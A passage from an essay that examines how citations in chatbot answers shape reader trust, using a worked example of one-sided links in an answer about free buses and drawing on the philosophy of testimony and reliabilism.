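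Readers' trust also depends on which source is named. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people identical articles but varied the stated source. For instance, they attributed an article on atomic submarines to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trustworthy sources changed more opinions at first, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later. People seemed to remember the argument better than its source. Naming a source may therefore protect readers only briefly unless they act on that information when they read it.

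The experiment had no version without a source, so it can't show how a bare assertion compares with either kind of name. The older studies also used human writing, where readers can still judge the author or newspaper when a citation is missing. A chatbot presents claims from thousands of writers in one voice, so readers lose more information when it omits a source. But people who already trust a chatbot may pay less attention to names. The small positive effect of citations probably carries over to chatbots, since Li and Aral, and Ding and colleagues, found something similar for whole answers, but the effect of wording such as "Nozick claimed" is much less certain.

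The most important unknown about asymmetric attribution is whether links on some claims raise trust in the claims next to them. An experimenter could write one answer to a disputed question and prepare four versions, with links on every claim, no claims, only the criticized claims or only the endorsed ones. Readers would then rate each claim separately. If links on the criticized claims also made readers more confident in the claims without links, uneven attribution would raise trust in the claims readers are least able to check. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 people per version if each person gave one rating.

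### An answer with links on one side

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their city should make its buses free, and the answer contains 20 claims. Eight oppose free buses, and the answer links each to a source before rebutting it. The other 12 support free buses and have no source. Three claims are wrong. One is a sourced claim that misreports a study critics rely on. The other two are unsourced claims, one with the wrong cost and one about a fall in traffic from free buses that never happened.

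A reader who follows every link can find at most one of the three errors, and may miss even that one if the linked page repeats it. The other two both support the answer's recommendation.

The table compares this answer with two others that have the same claims and errors but different links. It assumes that every link leads to an accurate source and that the reader notices any discrepancy.

| | Errors found in criticized claims | Errors found in endorsed claims | Total | Total if the reader opens one link in ten |
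|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8 links, all on criticized claims** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **8 links placed at random (average)** | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| **20 links** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 |

Moving the eight links hardly changes the total number of undetected errors, most of which are due to the 12 missing links. The uneven placement does affect which errors readers can find, because it prevents them from finding any in the case for free buses.

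The last column shows that adding links achieves little if people don't open them. This is a bigger problem for chatbots than for encyclopedias. If 10,000 people read a Wikipedia article and 1% follow a particular link, 100 people check that claim, and any of them can correct it for everyone else. A chatbot usually writes an answer for one person, who gets no benefit from other people's checking.

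Checking the linked claims can also make the reader too confident in the unlinked ones. In this answer, seven of the eight linked claims are right, so the reader may assume that the rest is about 88% accurate. Eight checks are too few to establish that, since one error in eight is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to about 53%. The checks also test only how accurately the chatbot reports its critics' sources, and it may do that well but often get other facts wrong.

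The reader can still search for claims that have no source, as many people in the surveys say they do, but that takes longer than opening a link. Searching is especially difficult when a claim is disputed, because the reader doesn't know whose view it is or who has argued against it.

### Relying on someone else's word

Relying on claims one can't check can be reasonable. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that people can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence, if they have good reason to think someone else has it. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, who had to rely on one another because none of them had the time or expertise to do all the work.

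Hardwig's argument depends on someone having the evidence. When the answer about buses links to a study, the reader can trust the researchers who collected the data, not only the chatbot. If the answer gives no source, the reader has only the chatbot to trust and can't tell whether the claim came from a researcher, an advertisement or, as the CREDIT experiment showed, the reader's own question. The model may not have used the page it cites, but the link still leads to someone whose evidence the reader can examine.

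*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber et al., 2010) describes how people judge what others tell them. They consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the content fits with what they already believe. When a chatbot makes a claim without naming a source, the reader can judge only the content and the chatbot in general. Judging the content was unreliable in Warren and colleagues' study, where participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In the answer about buses, the reader can ask who funded the studies against free travel but can't ask the same about the case in favor.

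Some philosophers think that a speaker's word gives listeners more than evidence. Richard Moran argued in 2005 that someone who tells you something gives you an assurance and takes responsibility for its being true. Speakers risk their reputation, and you can ask them how they know and later hold them to what they said. On this view, a chatbot's output isn't testimony, because no one takes responsibility for the individual sentence. The company has a reputation to lose, but it hasn't read the answer. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, but its reply may be a new justification rather than the reason for the original claim.

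The source of a claim matters more for some claims than for others. If a chatbot gives the prime factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them to check, so it doesn't matter who found them. But a first-person account of driving a bus on the first day of free travel is worthless as evidence if nobody had the experience. Most claims about politics or history fall between the two, because readers could check them in principle but usually rely on someone who already has.

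### When a reliable system may be enough

The opposing view is that a source deserves trust if it is usually right, whether or not it shows its reasons. Goldman argued more generally in 1979 that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. People trust a good thermometer without asking how it works, and they could treat a well-tested chatbot the same way.

The answer about buses gives this view some support. A reader who believes all 20 claims accepts three errors, and one who opens all eight links and catches the misreported study still accepts two. Checking helps even less as systems improve. If only 1% of claims were wrong, a reader would have to open about 100 links to find one error, and might reasonably decide not to bother.

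But readers need to know how reliable the system is. They can't use an average of 85% to identify which three claims about buses are wrong, and they can't estimate the accuracy of unlinked claims from that of linked ones. Independent tests could provide a figure for reliability, as long as they cover the same kind of claim. Readers would probably take it seriously, because when Warren and colleagues revealed whether an answer had been right, trust changed far more than it had with any label, and the effect of the labels disappeared.

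The thermometer comparison works less well for disputed claims. Engineers can test a thermometer against a known temperature, and researchers can test a chatbot on the cost of running buses. But researchers have no agreed answer for testing whether free travel is fairer than lower taxes, or whether fair principles are the ones people would choose without knowing their place in society. A system could be right about every checkable fact and still take one side on such questions, and readers couldn't learn from its accuracy record that the idea about fair principles is Rawls's.
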